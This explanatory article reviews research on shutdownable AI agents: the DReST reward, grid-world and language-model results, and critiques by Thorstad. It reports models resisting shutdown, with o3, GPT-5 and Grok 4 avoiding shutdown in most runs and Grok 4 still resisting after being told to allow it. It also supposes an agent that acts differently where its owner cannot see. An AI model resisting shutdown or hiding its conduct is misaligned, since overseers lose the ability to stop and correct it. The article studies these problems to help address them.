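The usual training methods favour one best action in each situation, so training an agent to choose randomly takes an unusual reward. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley) reports an early test of one such reward, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), used to train simple agents in small grid worlds. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) then tests whether the behaviour carries over to grids the agent has never seen.

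In each grid, the agent moves around collecting coins until shutdown, and it can delay shutdown by stepping on a button. In one example, it can reach a coin worth 2 before the usual shutdown, or press the button and have time to reach a coin worth 4. The agent plays the same grid 32 times in a row. In round i, a coin worth c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where a is how often the agent has already chosen its current length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect at that length, and λ is 0.9.

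Dividing by m, the maximum number of coins the agent could collect, means that 2 coins out of a possible 2 earn as much as 4 out of 4. The other factor rewards variety. If the agent pressed the button in the first two rounds, pressing it again in the third earns 0.9, while leaving it alone earns 0.9⁻¹ ≈ 1.11. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it can't alternate, so its best policy is to press the button half the time.

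Cullen and colleagues use two measures:

- *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available at the length it chose.
- *Neutrality* as a score is −Σ p·log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time.

They trained agents on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids with new designs.

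| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

An agent that chose one length about 79% of the time in every grid would have a neutrality of 0.75, so these agents were well short of an even split. The DReST agents' higher usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, and the researchers suggest that acting at random kept the DReST agents from memorising those grids.

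### Do language models learn it?

An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported that DReST roughly halved the probability that two language models would pay to influence their shutdown. The researchers later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused the language-model results. They repeated the experiments with larger models, shuffling the options and letting the models reason before answering.

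The October 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports training four models on 2,048 prompts. Most prompts had the model choose both when to shut down and whether to do a better or worse job. The models varied their choice of shutdown time much more after DReST training than after ordinary training, with neutrality between 0.65 and 0.88 compared with at most 0.06. After DReST training, they still almost always chose the better job.

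The more important test used 500 prompts of a kind the models hadn't trained on, including the choice about the legal brief. In each one, choosing to delay shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at both lengths. In another 300 prompts, the gain in expected score was only small. The table shows how often the models chose to delay shutdown.

| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, DReST | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, DReST |
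|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

A fully neutral model would never pay. DReST moved all four models closer to neutrality, but each still paid in at least about two thirds of its answers on the main test. Training a model to choose at random between fixed lengths therefore doesn't reliably produce the neutrality that Thornley derives from it.

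Other results count against the possibility that the training simply made the models more erratic. Two models fell below 50% on the small-gain test, which extra randomness alone wouldn't cause. The models still influenced shutdown in at least 95% of answers when this improved the score at one length without lowering it at the other. They did so in only 3% to 8% of answers when it lowered both the expected score and the score at each length. But all of these were written choices about imaginary shutdowns, and the researchers haven't yet tried the method on agents that use computers.

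### What the usefulness score leaves out

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that measuring usefulness separately at each length hides a loss of performance. In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, an agent that presses the button half the time collects 3 on average, while one that always presses it collects 4, yet both have a usefulness of 1. If the far coin were worth 100, the averages would be 51 and 100, and both would still have a usefulness of 1.

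Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they would be richer if they hadn't paid their taxes. This reasoning ignores that paying taxes makes jail less likely. Similarly, the neutral agent ignores that pressing the button gives it more time to do good work.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They use it because scoring agents on total coins would teach the agents to prefer longer trajectories, which the training is meant to prevent. That is a fair defence of the training target, but with this measure, the table of grid results doesn't show that DReST agents collected more coins overall. The researchers plan to measure ordinary usefulness in later work.

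Thornley responds to the worry about performance by arguing that a neutral agent can still make long-term investments and avoid accidents. It performs worse only when it would have to give something up to delay its own shutdown. Owners can reduce that loss by deciding how long the agent should run, so the loss seems smaller in practice than in the grid. It would matter more for an agent that works unsupervised for months and is the only one to know that a job needs another week.

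### Complying when someone asks

Thorstad also questions whether the problem requires such an unusual solution. Under Thornley's 2024 theorem, an agent will try to prevent anyone from pressing its off switch if it prefers what it expects to happen when the switch isn't pressed. Thorstad replies that this preference is the one the agent has before anyone asks it to stop. A dog that finds something disgusting on a walk prefers to eat it, but may prefer to drop it once its owner says so.

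A request to shut down can change an agent's preferences in two ways. First, it is evidence that continuing would be harmful, which matters to an agent that wants good results. Second, it becomes part of the history, so an agent that respects people's wishes can object to defying a request even if it wouldn't object to tampering with a switch that nobody wants to use. This preference depends on the history, like the rule about deleting a file only with permission.

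*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also includes the instruction in the decision problem. It models shutdown as an *assistance game*, in which the AI tries to satisfy a person's preferences, and pairs each possible act with an instruction to shut down or not.

Thorstad finds some support for conditional compliance in an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. In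 a separate test of three leading models, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance by explaining how to comply.

These results suggest that much of the resistance came from conflicting instructions. They don't show how a model with a strong goal of its own would behave, which is the case Thornley designed POST for. Thornley proposes first training agents to want what people want and to dislike resisting shutdown, with POST as a third line of defence in case both fail. Thorstad replies that an agent can be far from perfectly aligned and still care enough about people to stop when they warn it of a catastrophe.

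Conditional compliance has another weakness, because an agent that obeys every request may still prefer that nobody makes one. Similarly, a dog that drops things on command can learn to eat them where its owner can't see. POST would address this problem, since hiding takes effort and only delays shutdown. Thornley expects POST to be easier to train reliably than good values, because it is a simple condition and developers can easily observe when an agent shuts down. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well POST and other conditions carry over to new situations.
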